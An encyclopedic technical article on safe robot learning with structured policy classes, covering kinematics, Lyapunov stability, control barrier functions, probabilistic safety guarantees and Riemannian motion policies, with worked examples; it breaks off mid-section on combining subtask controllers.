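# Safe robot learning with structured policy classes: formal guarantees, data efficiency and the trade-off between structure and data

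## Robot policies, learning and known structure

A structured policy class is a restricted family of robot behaviours within which a learning algorithm searches for a good one. Engineers build the family from what they know before training, such as the lengths of an arm's links, the angles its joints can reach, and the way a job splits into smaller jobs. Robot learning, in which robots acquire behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, more commonly uses a general-purpose neural network that can represent almost any behaviour. With a well-built structured class, a mathematical proof covers every behaviour the algorithm could return, as long as the proof's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings are true. It might show, for example, that the arm always stays inside a permitted region. The approach combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of steering physical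 systems.

### Policies and how robots learn them

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve. For a rigid arm bolted to a table, the joint angles and velocities usually suffice, regardless of how the arm reached them. An action, which control theorists call an "input" or "control", is a command the robot can give at a given moment, such as a motor torque, joint velocity or joint acceleration. A policy is a rule that maps the state, or sensor readings used in its place, to an action. Many learned policies are probabilistic. They assign a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$, and the robot samples an action from that distribution.

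A policy class is the set of all policies that a learning algorithm can choose from. For a neural network with a fixed layout, each setting $\theta$ of the weights gives one policy $\pi_\theta$ in the class, and training is a search for a good $\theta$. If the network has millions of weights, the class may contain policies that pour coffee and policies that drive the gripper into the table at full speed, and the algorithm can distinguish them only through data.

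In imitation learning, an expert, often a person steering the robot by remote control (teleoperation), demonstrates the task, and the algorithm searches for a policy that reproduces what the expert did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on recorded pairs of state and action. It adjusts $\theta$ until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has less data behind it and errs more, so the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard remedy called DAgger, in which the robot runs its own policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the robot visited, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. This reduces the shift but requires the expert to remain available.

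Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of expert demonstrations. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward $r_t$, and the algorithm searches for the policy that maximises the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Someone must still write a reward function that captures what they want, and the robot has to try actions whose results the algorithm cannot yet predict. Le notes in *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (2020), a Caltech thesis, that even when each decision is independent of the others, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best may take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, which means four times as much data to halve the error.

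### Why generic learning struggles with robots

In the University of Washington thesis *Exploiting Structure in Learning*, Li (2023) says that learning algorithms for robots must be safe and efficient. Safety violations during training or use can endanger people, the surroundings and the robot itself. Efficiency matters because collecting samples takes a great deal of time and human effort.

Training can damage a robot gradually. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot platform for reinforcement learning research, reports that the robot wore holes in its feet as it learned, so its body was changing while the policy adapted to it. A human supervisor can step in before something worse happens, but Liu et al. argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that fatigue, reaction delay and cost limit how long and how widely robots can train under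 supervision.

The effort needed to collect robot data varies with the set-up but is never negligible. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) models teleoperation as occupying two people and yielding about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds of human time per demonstration of a simpler kind, including resets, so 150 demonstrations take two hours. In reinforcement learning on hardware, every practice attempt takes robot time and human attention and wears the robot, according to *Practice Is Not Free* (2026). As a result, robot data is scarce. *HumanScale* (2026) puts all public robot data at roughly 20,000 hours, while a single collection of video of human activity contains a million hours.

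Synthetic data is now easing the efficiency problem. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to rebuild tasks in simulation and a video model to make the results look photographic. An hour of this data cost $107 on average, compared with a quote of $117 for teleoperation in China and $290 for labour alone in North America. Policies trained only on the synthetic data succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, while those trained on the same number of teleoperated episodes succeeded in 84. The result is strong but covers only five tasks. Policies can also exploit inaccuracies in a simulator instead of learning motions that carry over to hardware, as happened in early experiments for *The Open Ant*.

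Data that is easier to obtain also improves safety less than efficiency, because it does not limit what a policy will do in states the data never covered. For example, *RMP²* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a paper on structured policies for robot arms, notes that a policy that has only practised going to the left of a room often cannot go to the right.

### A three-link arm

That failure is all the more frustrating because engineers know so much about a robot before it starts to learn. Li uses a planar arm as a running example: three rigid links connect end to end at three rotating joints, all in one plane, and the tip has to reach a target without any part of the arm hitting three pillars. The joint angles $q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ fix the position of every point on the arm, and the set of all possible joint angles is the joint space, or configuration space. The job, however, concerns the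 position of the tip, which is a point $x$ in a different space, the task space. A function $\psi$, the task map, connects them. If the links have lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$ and each angle is measured from the direction of the previous link, school trigonometry gives

$$
x = \psi(q) = \begin{pmatrix} \ell_1\cos q_1 + \ell_2\cos(q_1+q_2) + \ell_3\cos(q_1+q_2+q_3)\\ \ell_1\sin q_1 + \ell_2\sin(q_1+q_2) + \ell_3\sin(q_1+q_2+q_3)\end{pmatrix}.
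$$

Joint angles go in and a tip position comes out. Differentiating with respect to time links the velocities:

$$
\dot x = J(q)\,\dot q, \qquad J(q) = \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial q}.
$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian. It has one row for each tip coordinate and one column for each joint, and each entry gives the speed of the tip in one direction per unit of turning speed at one joint. Suppose that every link is one metre long, that the first lies flat along the horizontal axis and that the other two point straight up, so that the tip sits at $(1, 2)$. Then

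$$
J = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -2 & -1\\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Turning only the first joint, at 0.1 radians per second, moves the tip left at 0.2 metres per second and up at 0.1. The arm has one more joint than it needs, since three angles control two coordinates. If the second joint turns at some rate and the third turns the opposite way at twice that rate, the tip stays still for a moment while the arm folds beneath it.

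None of this requires data. A generic network that maps joint angles to joint accelerations has to learn the same trigonometry from examples, and learn it accurately in every region of joint space where the robot will work.

### What engineers know before learning

The geometry of the arm is only one kind of known structure, meaning facts about the robot or task that are available before learning. The main kinds are these:

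- Kinematics, the geometry of how joints move links. The manufacturer supplies it, as Li and colleagues point out, and the task map follows from it.
- Dynamics, the relation between forces and motion. Given the masses of the links, an engineer can calculate the torque that holds the arm still against gravity.
- Limits on joints and speeds. A joint may turn only so far before it meets a hard stop, and a motor has a top speed.
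- Division into subtasks. For the three-link arm, "reach the target" and "stay clear of each pillar" are separate jobs that share the same joints.
- Partial hand-made solutions. An existing controller may do most of the work, and a residual policy then adds a learned correction to it. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* takes a neighbouring route and keeps the learned policy close to a hand-designed one.
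- Symmetries. If somebody rotates the target and all the pillars by 30 degrees around the base of the planar arm, the right motion is the old one with 30 degrees added to the first joint angle, so long as that joint can turn that far.

Some of these facts are more certain than others. Link lengths are about as certain as anything in robotics, but friction and the weight of an unfamiliar object are often guesses. If a proof relies on a guess that is wrong, its guarantee may not hold on the real robot.

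### Where the knowledge goes

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four points at which this kind of knowledge can enter the learning process: the training data, the set of candidate models, the learning algorithm and the finished model. In robotics, the set of candidate models is the policy class. Where the knowledge enters matters, for example, when a joint must never turn past 150 degrees in either direction.

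An engineer can put the limit into the training data by recording or simulating only motions that stay within it. The policy will then tend to stay within the limit near the data, but nothing enforces the limit further away.

Putting the joint limit into a reinforcement learning algorithm means changing the reward to $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ measures how far the joint went past the limit and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. This is easy to do and very common. But the penalty has no effect until the robot has violated the limit at least once, and even then it doesn't rule out further violations. If $\lambda$ is too small, the best-scoring policy may still break the limit whenever that speeds up the task, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the robot may hardly move.

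A safety filter is a separate module that checks each action of the finished model while the robot runs and replaces any that would break the limit. It can enforce the limit strictly, but a policy trained without the filter may depend on the actions that the filter replaces.

The last option is to build the limit into the policy class. Let the network compute any number $z_\theta(s)$ it likes, and command the joint angle

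$$
q_{\text{cmd}} = 150^\circ \cdot \tanh\big(z_\theta(s)\big).
$$

Since $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, the command respects the limit for every state $s$ and every weight setting $\theta$, including the random weights at the start of training. A penalty or a careful dataset doesn't guarantee this, because it shapes the policy that training is likely to find but leaves the bad policies in the class. Such guarantees can be narrow. This one bounds the commanded angle, but the joint itself has momentum, so whether it stops in time depends on the dynamics, and proving that it does requires more advanced methods.

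These options overlap. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places the safety filter inside the training loop, where it corrects the robot's exploratory actions. If the learning algorithm also accounts for these corrections when it adjusts the weights, the filter is in effect the final layer of the policy, and so part of the policy class. The survey also covers knowledge supplied as an extra input. In one example, an adaptive cruise controller collided less often when it received a computed "jam-avoiding distance" alongside its usual readings. Helpful information typically makes failures less frequent, whereas a structured class aims to rule them out under stated assumptions.

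Restricting the policy class can exclude good policies as well as dangerous ones. Most earlier work on smooth policies, for instance, used simple classes such as linear models, which Le, Kang and colleagues judged too restrictive in *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction* (2016). Much of the research since then has tried to allow more flexible policies while keeping the guarantee.

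### From operational space control to learned policies

The control-theoretic half of the idea is much older than the learning half. In 1987 Oussama Khatib proposed operational space control, a way to specify a robot's behaviour in task space and compute the joint commands that produce it. Khatib worked with joint torques; Li presents a version for joint accelerations, which runs in three steps. First compute the position and velocity of the tip from the joints, using $\psi$ and $J$. Next choose the acceleration that the tip ought to have, for example

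$$
\ddot x_{\text{des}} = \ddot x_d - K_p (x - x_d) - K_d(\dot x - \dot x_d),
$$

where $x_d$ is the target's position and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are diagonal matrices of positive numbers, the gains. The $K_p$ term pulls the tip towards the target like a spring, and the $K_d$ term acts as a brake. Finally, translate the result back to the joints. Differentiating $\dot x = J\dot q$ once more gives $\ddot x = J\ddot q + \dot J\dot q$, and solving for the joint accelerations yields

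$$
\ddot q = J^{\dagger}\big(\ddot x_{\text{des}} - \dot J\,\dot q\big),
$$

where $J^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest joint accelerations that do the job. Because of the spare joint, the arm may keep folding and unfolding after the tip has arrived, so practitioners commonly add damping that acts only on this leftover motion.

Khatib's method involves no learning, but treating its gains as parameters for an algorithm to tune turns it into a small structured policy class. The error $e = x - x_d$ obeys $\ddot e + K_d\dot e + K_p e = 0$ and shrinks to zero for every choice of positive gains, even if the algorithm picks ones that make the motion sluggish or jerky. This holds as long as the robot delivers the commanded accelerations and the Jacobian keeps full rank, meaning that the joints can still move the tip in every direction.

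This small policy class cannot keep the arm from hitting the pillars. Collision avoidance involves many points along the arm, all of which move when the first joint moves, and simply averaging a reaching controller with several avoidance controllers does not generally give a good policy. Riemannian motion policies address this problem by pairing each subtask's desired acceleration with a matrix that represents its importance, and Li's work builds on them.

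Le, Kang and colleagues built smoothness into a policy class for imitation learning. A model $f$, which can be arbitrarily complex, predicts an action, a simple model $h$ extrapolates another from recent actions, and the policy outputs an action close to both. If closeness means squared distance, with weight $\lambda$ on $h$, the output is the weighted average $(f + \lambda h)/(1+\lambda)$.

Le's thesis generalised the approach under the name structured policy learning, and sorted structure into three groups. Value-based structure constrains a policy's expected score, for instance by capping a measure of risk. Model-based structure is partial knowledge of the environment or the task, such as a hierarchy of subtasks. Policy-based structure is built into the policy class, so that the trained policy is, at least approximately, "correct-by-construction". Le recommends it where a constraint is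 hard to express as a score, but finding a good policy can be harder because standard algorithms may not work well inside an unusual class. For policies written as short programs, Le and collaborators alternated between an ordinary reinforcement learning step in an unrestricted policy space and imitation to find the best matching program. In a driving simulator, these programs generalised better to unseen environments than policies from reinforcement learning alone.

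Li and colleagues propose restricting robot learning to controllers with provable properties such as stability, which roughly means that the motion settles down instead of growing without bound. Their framework also lets engineers choose which subtasks to learn from data. For example, an engineer can write the collision-avoidance part by hand and have the robot learn how to reach with its arm.

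## What a formal safety guarantee says

A formal guarantee is a proven statement that a property holds if certain assumptions about the robot, its sensors and its starting state are true. For example, the error of Khatib's reaching controller shrinks to zero under two such assumptions. Whether the assumptions behind a guarantee are true of a particular robot on a particular day is an empirical question.

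Better mathematics cannot remove the need for assumptions. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, point out that nobody can ensure safety in general without some initial information about how the robot moves. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey that covers both control theory and reinforcement learning, likewise trace every guarantee to the assumptions and structure in the statement of the problem. They model the robot as

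$$
x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),
$$

where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $w_k$ is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A guarantee might assume that $f_k$ is accurate to within a known error, that $w_k$ never exceeds some size, and that the robot can measure $x_k$. Suppose a joint sensor reads 10 degrees too low. A proof that the measured angle stays below 150 degrees is still correct, but the arm may be at 160.

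### Four claims that share the word "safe"

Researchers use "safe" for claims of very different strength, which Brunke and colleagues sort into levels. For the 150-degree joint limit, let $c = |q| - 150^\circ$, so the robot respects the limit whenever $c \le 0$.

Under Safety Level III, the strongest guarantee, the robot satisfies the hard constraint $c \le 0$ at every time step, as long as the assumptions hold.

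Level II requires each constraint to hold with probability at least $p$ at each time step, $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$. Over a whole episode, this guarantee can be much weaker than $p$ suggests. With $p = 0.999$ and a controller that acts 50 times a second, a ten-second episode has 500 steps at which a violation could occur. If violations at different steps were independent, only about 61% of episodes would be free of them. Real violations tend to cluster, which may raise that figure, but without further information the guarantee implies only that at least half of all episodes are free of violations.

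At Level I, the designer merely encourages the robot to respect the constraint. A penalty in the reward belongs here, and so does a limit on expected cost,

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c_k\right] \le d,
$$

where $c_k$ is now a cost at step $k$, for instance 1 if the joint is past its limit and 0 if it isn't. With $d = 1$, a policy may behave perfectly in 99 episodes and spend 100 steps past the limit in the next. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that it does not guarantee a cost below $d$ on every trajectory. The paper also proves a high-probability result, which is easy to misread as a claim about individual accidents. It actually concerns the learning process: with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy that the algorithm runs during training meets the limit on average cost.

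People also call a robot safe when it has not failed in tests. Supporting this claim requires no model of the robot, only independent trials under conditions like those of later use, so the results do not carry over to a new kitchen or a heavier cup. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Physical AI* that the upper bound is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering it below 1% takes 299 such trials.

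*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating finished policies, extends the calculation to tests with some failures. It also distinguishes two numbers that people often confuse: the confidence level, which is how sure the tester is of the bound, and the reliability threshold, which is the failure rate the operator will tolerate. Twenty trials without a failure can certify a failure rate below 20% with 95% confidence, but not one below 5%.

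### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A robot arm that never moves satisfies a hard constraint on its joint angles but does nothing useful. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) use the distinction between safety and liveness that Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, such as a robot leaving its permitted region, and liveness means that good things eventually happen, such as the robot reaching its goal.

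Control theorists have traditionally put more effort into liveness, through the study of stability. An equilibrium $x_e$ is a state in which the system remains if it starts there. Li defines three grades of stability for such a point:

- It is stable if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a system starting within $\delta$ of $x_e$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever.
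- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every system that starts close enough to $x_e$ converges to it.
- It is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and the system converges to it from every starting state.

A motionless robot, with $\dot x = 0$, is stable at every point, because choosing $\delta = \varepsilon$ satisfies the definition. It isn't asymptotically stable, since it never gets any closer to its goal. Even asymptotic stability doesn't limit how long the robot takes to converge.

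Checking these definitions directly would mean solving the equations of motion for every possible starting state. A Lyapunov function avoids this because its rate of change can be checked at each state without solving the equations. It is a function $V$ of the state that equals zero at $x_e$, is positive everywhere else and never increases as the system moves, so that $\dot V \le 0$. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way. If such a function exists, $x_e$ is stable. If $\dot V$ is strictly negative everywhere except at $x_e$, then $x_e$ is asymptotically stable, and the result becomes global if $V$ also grows without limit far from $x_e$.

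### A worked example

Li illustrates the method with a system that has a position $x_1$, a velocity $x_2$ and an acceleration $u$ that the controller chooses:

$$
\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad u = -x_1 - x_2 .
$$

One can picture a cart on a straight track with its target at zero. This is the reaching controller again, in one dimension and with both gains equal to 1, so $-x_1$ is the spring and $-x_2$ the brake. Take

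$$
V = \tfrac12\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2\right).
$$

The chain rule gives its rate of change along the motion:

$$
\dot V = x_1\dot x_1 + x_2\dot x_2 = x_1x_2 + x_2(-x_1 - x_2) = -x_2^2 \le 0 .
$$

The spring converts one part of $V$ into the other without changing the total, and the brake can only reduce $V$, so $V$ never increases. On a graph with position on one axis and velocity on the other, $V$ is half the squared distance from the origin, so that distance never increases either. A cart that starts within $\varepsilon$ of the origin therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ of it, which proves stability with $\delta = \varepsilon$.

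The calculation does not yet prove that the cart reaches its target, because $\dot V$ is zero at any position where the velocity is zero. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, for example, the cart is at rest one metre from its target. The theorem for asymptotic stability requires $\dot V < 0$ there, so it doesn't apply and cannot rule out that the cart stays where it is.

LaSalle's invariance principle fills this gap. It applies to a closed and bounded region that the system never leaves and in which $\dot V \le 0$. Every trajectory that starts in the region approaches the largest subset of it in which $\dot V = 0$ everywhere and the system could remain forever.

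For the cart, the region can be a disc of any radius around the origin, because the distance from the origin never grows. The points with $\dot V = 0$ are those with $x_2 = 0$. To stay among them, the cart must keep its velocity at zero, so its acceleration must also be zero. When $x_2 = 0$, the acceleration is $-x_1$, so the cart can stay at rest only at the origin. Every trajectory that starts in the disc therefore converges to the origin, and because the disc can have any radius, the convergence is global.

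The stability proof is correct for these equations, but they do not include obstacles, so it does not rule out collisions. Solving the equations for a cart that starts at rest at $x_1 = 1$ shows that it overshoots the target and reaches $x_1 \approx -0.16$ after about 3.6 seconds before turning back. It would therefore hit a wall 10 centimetres beyond the target. A robot can also collide with something before it reaches the target. A point robot in the plane that starts from rest and uses this controller on each axis travels in a straight line to its target, and would hit any pillar on that line.

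A Lyapunov function can sometimes also prove safety. If the cart starts at rest 8 centimetres from the target, its distance from the origin on the graph never exceeds 0.08, so it cannot reach a wall 10 centimetres away. But Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the system can never leave any level set of $V$ that it has entered. A robot that has to back away from its target to get around a pillar would break the condition, even with plenty of free space behind it.

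### Forward invariance and barrier functions

Safety requires a less demanding condition, called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. A robot is safe in this sense if its safe set, the set of states it is allowed to be in, is forward invariant. Engineers usually describe the safe set by a smooth function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall.

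In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that, as long as the slope of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ at every boundary point. This means that a robot at the edge must not be moving outwards. The condition gives a controller no guidance until the robot reaches the edge. Some later methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that this stricter condition makes every smaller set of the form $h \ge \text{constant}$ invariant too, so the robot could never get closer to the wall than it already was.

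The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

$$
\dot h \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \gamma > 0 .
$$

A control barrier function is a function $h$ for which the robot has, in every relevant state, at least one available action that meets this condition. (Ames and colleagues allow a more general increasing function in place of $\gamma h$.) To see why the condition keeps $h$ non-negative, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiate:

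$$
\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}h\right) = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h + \gamma h\right) \ge 0 .
$$

The product never decreases, so $e^{\gamma t}h(t) \ge h(0)$, which means that

$$
h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t} .
$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. When the controller sets the robot's velocity directly and $h$ is the distance to the wall, the condition caps the approach speed at $\gamma h$. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 5 centimetres. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the set, $h$ is negative, so $-\gamma h$ is positive and the robot must move back towards the boundary.

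Distance alone is a poor choice of $h$ for real robots because they have momentum. A robot that approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs a metre to stop. At that speed half a metre from the wall, it violates no constraint, but no action can prevent the crash. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore reserves the term "safe set" for a forward invariant subset of the states that the constraints permit.

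Ames and colleagues give a recipe for finding such a subset. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and define $h$ as the smallest clearance that would occur during it. For distance $D$, approach speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, this gives

$$
h = D - \frac{v^2}{2a} .
$$

In the example above, $h = 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the set correctly excludes the state from which the robot cannot stop in time. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, so the robot has at least one action that meets the barrier condition from any state inside the set.

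A barrier function does not move the robot towards its goal, since a motionless arm also satisfies the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues therefore combine it with a Lyapunov function, which drives progress towards the goal, in an optimisation problem that the controller solves at each instant. Only the Lyapunov condition has a slack variable, which lets the controller violate it for a penalty. When the two conditions conflict, the robot gives up progress and keeps its distance from the wall. For many robots the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the action, so a network can enforce it in its last layer.

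### Guarantees from samples

A hard guarantee needs a model that covers the worst case. Where disturbances are random or the dynamics are unknown, researchers can prove probabilistic guarantees instead. Bastani and colleagues assume an approximate model plus a random disturbance of limited size, and call a policy $\varepsilon$-safe if, from every permitted start, it stays within the safe set with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Their algorithm checks safety by sampling, so unrepresentative samples can make the check wrong. Their theorem therefore states that the resulting policy is $\varepsilon$-safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

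Before each action, the algorithm simulates one step of the learned policy followed by a simpler backup policy, such as braking. It runs $K$ of these simulations with different random disturbances and permits the learned action only if the backup reaches safety in all of them. $K$ must satisfy $(1-\varepsilon)^K \le \delta$, the same formula as for test trials without failures. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1%, each decision takes 459 simulations. To cover an unlimited running time, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ must shrink at every step, so the number of simulations keeps growing. Bastani and colleagues expect practitioners to hold $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ constant and accept a guarantee that applies only to each individual step.

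Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring probability into training itself and do not need a known model. Their constraint covers a whole episode:

$$
\Pr\left(s_t \in \mathcal C \ \text{for all } t = 0,\dots,T\right) \ge 1 - \delta ,
$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the safe set. This is more demanding than the same probability at each separate step. Let $V_1(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy with weights $\theta$ falls short of the required probability, so that the policy meets the constraint when $V_1(\theta) \le 0$. (It is unrelated to the Lyapunov function $V$.) At each update, the algorithm looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to the one that ordinary reinforcement learning would take, subject to

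$$
\alpha V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi\rVert^2 \le 0 ,
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. With $h = -V_1$, this is a barrier condition with an extra margin, applied to the policy's weights as they change during training. It keeps the weights inside the set of acceptable policies, much as an ordinary barrier function keeps a robot away from a wall. A structured policy class has no such set to stay inside, because its proof covers every setting of the weights.

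The algorithm can only estimate $V_1$ and its gradient from practice episodes, so the barrier is somewhat blurred. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the constraint, then with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$ all policies over $K$ updates satisfy $V_1(\theta_t) \le \bar c$, where

$$
\bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{\left(\sqrt d\,\tilde\zeta + \epsilon\right)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - L\,\eta)} .
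$$

Here $\zeta$ and $\tilde\zeta$ bound the systematic errors in the estimates of $V_1$ and its gradient, $\epsilon$ is the sampling error, and $\bar\delta$ is the chance that the errors at one update exceed these values. The number of weights is $d$, the largest step size is $\eta$, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. If the first policy violates the constraint, the size of the violation decays towards $\bar c$ as training continues. To make the original constraint hold exactly, an engineer can tighten it by $\bar c$ in advance.

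The number of episodes the bound requires grows slightly faster than $d$. The hidden layers of the network for the squatting task below contain about 164,000 weights. Even with favorable values for the other constants (gradient samples no larger than 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\delta = 10^{-5}$), the bound requires around 800 million episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

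The method still worked well in those experiments. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, then ran the policies on the real robot without further training. The robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. The new method learned both motions within these limits, but standard reinforcement learning did not. On the squatting task, it was also safer than two established methods for constrained learning. Adding a penalty to the reward worked about as well, but only with the right weight, which varied greatly between tasks. A small Crazyflie drone, trained in the same way, avoided moving obstacles in a real arena.

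The guarantee does not cover these policies. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments break some of its assumptions, including those about the number of episodes and the step size. Training on the probability constraint tended to stall, so they used an expected-cost limit instead. Without discounting, this limit would imply the original constraint, but they discounted later costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so violations late in an episode count for very little. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, their formula then bounds the probability of a violation at about 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Restoring the guarantee would require a cost limit about thirty times stricter. The evidence for these policies is therefore their low violation rates in simulation and their successful hardware runs. The paper does not report the number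 of hardware runs, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate from them, even with the $3/n$ rule.

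## Combining subtask controllers into one stable policy

Some policy classes have a guarantee that requires no practice episodes, because the proof depends only on how the policy is constructed. One such class for robot arms combines Riemannian motion policies (RMPs), each of which pairs a desired acceleration with a weight matrix. *Riemannian Motion Policies* (Ratliff, Issac and Kappler, 2018) introduced RMPs. *RMPflow* (Cheng, Mukadam and colleagues, 2020) gave an algorithm for combining many RMPs into one policy, along with conditions under which the combined policy is stable. Li extends the proof to a broader range of RMPs and uses a simpler algorithm called RMP2 (also written RMP²).

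### Weighing desired accelerations

Each subtask $k$ has its own task map $\psi_k$ from the joint positions $q$ to coordinates $x_k$. For avoiding a pillar, $x_k$ can be a single number, the distance between the pillar and one point on the arm. Li represents the three-link arm by nine such control points, three on each link, so three pillars give 27 avoidance subtasks. As in operational space control, velocities and accelerations follow from the Jacobian $J_k$ of the task map:

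$$
\dot x_k = J_k\,\dot q, \qquad \ddot x_k = J_k\,\ddot q + c_k, \qquad c_k = \dot J_k\,\dot q .
$$

The curvature term $c_k$ is the acceleration that $x_k$ has even when every joint turns at constant speed, since points on a turning arm move along curves.

An RMP is the pair $(M_k, a_k)$. The vector $a_k$ is the desired acceleration of $x_k$, and $M_k$ is the weight matrix. Both can change with the subtask's position and velocity. The joints usually cannot deliver every desired acceleration at once, so the policy chooses the joint acceleration that minimises the weighted squared error:

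$$
\ddot q = \arg\min_{a}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12 \left\lVert J_k a + c_k - a_k \right\rVert^2_{M_k}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_M^2 = v^\top M v .
$$

$K$ is the number of subtasks and $a$ is a candidate joint acceleration, so $J_k a + c_k$ is the acceleration that subtask $k$ would actually get. At any given moment the robot's state fixes $J_k$, $c_k$, $M_k$ and $a_k$, which makes this an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution:

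$$
\ddot q = \Big(\underbrace{\sum_k J_k^\top M_k J_k}_{M}\Big)^{\dagger}\ \underbrace{\sum_k J_k^\top M_k\,(a_k - c_k)}_{f} .
$$

The vector $f$ acts like a force on the joints and $M$ like their inertia, though neither has to match the robot's physical forces or masses. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when $M$ is invertible.

With a single joint and both subtasks measured directly in its angle, every $J_k$ is 1, every $c_k$ is 0, and the formula is a weighted average. Suppose that the goal subtask has a desired acceleration of $+1$ and weight 1, and the obstacle subtask a desired acceleration of $-3$ and weight $w$. The joint then accelerates at

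$$
\ddot q = \frac{1 - 3w}{1 + w} .
$$

Far from the obstacle, where $w = 0.1$, this is about $+0.64$, and the joint still heads for its goal. It is $-1$ when $w = 1$ and $-2.6$ close to the obstacle, where $w = 9$.

To switch a subtask off, an engineer has to set its weight to zero, not just its desired acceleration. If the obstacle subtask had a desired acceleration of zero but kept its weight of 9, the joint would accelerate towards the goal at only 0.1, even after moving clear of the obstacle. RMPflow therefore makes the avoidance weight depend on velocity as well as distance, so a nearby obstacle has little effect once the robot is moving away from it.

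The weight is a matrix because an obstacle matters more in some directions than in others. Suppose a point robot moves in a plane, and its goal subtask has a desired acceleration of 1 to the right and 1 upwards, with weight 1 in both directions. An obstacle on the right adds a desired acceleration of 3 to the left and 0 vertically. If the obstacle's weight is 9 in every direction, the robot accelerates left at 2.6 and upwards at only 0.1, although moving upwards would take it past the obstacle. If the weight is 9 horizontally and 0 vertically, the upward acceleration stays at 1.

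Cheng and colleagues tested directional weights on a simulated two-armed ABB YuMi robot, in six cluttered scenes with 20 targets each. RMPflow, which uses these weights, caused no collisions in the 120 trials. Controllers that weighted all directions equally collided in most trials at their weaker settings. Increasing their avoidance and posture weights reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, and it made the robot slower and worse at reaching its targets.

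### How stable controllers become unstable together

Weights that change with the state can make a robot unstable even if every subtask controller is stable by itself. For example, two controllers might pull a cart towards the same point on a frictionless track, one like a stiff spring, with acceleration $-4x$, and the other like a soft spring, with acceleration $-x$. Under either one alone, the cart swings back and forth and never goes beyond its starting distance.

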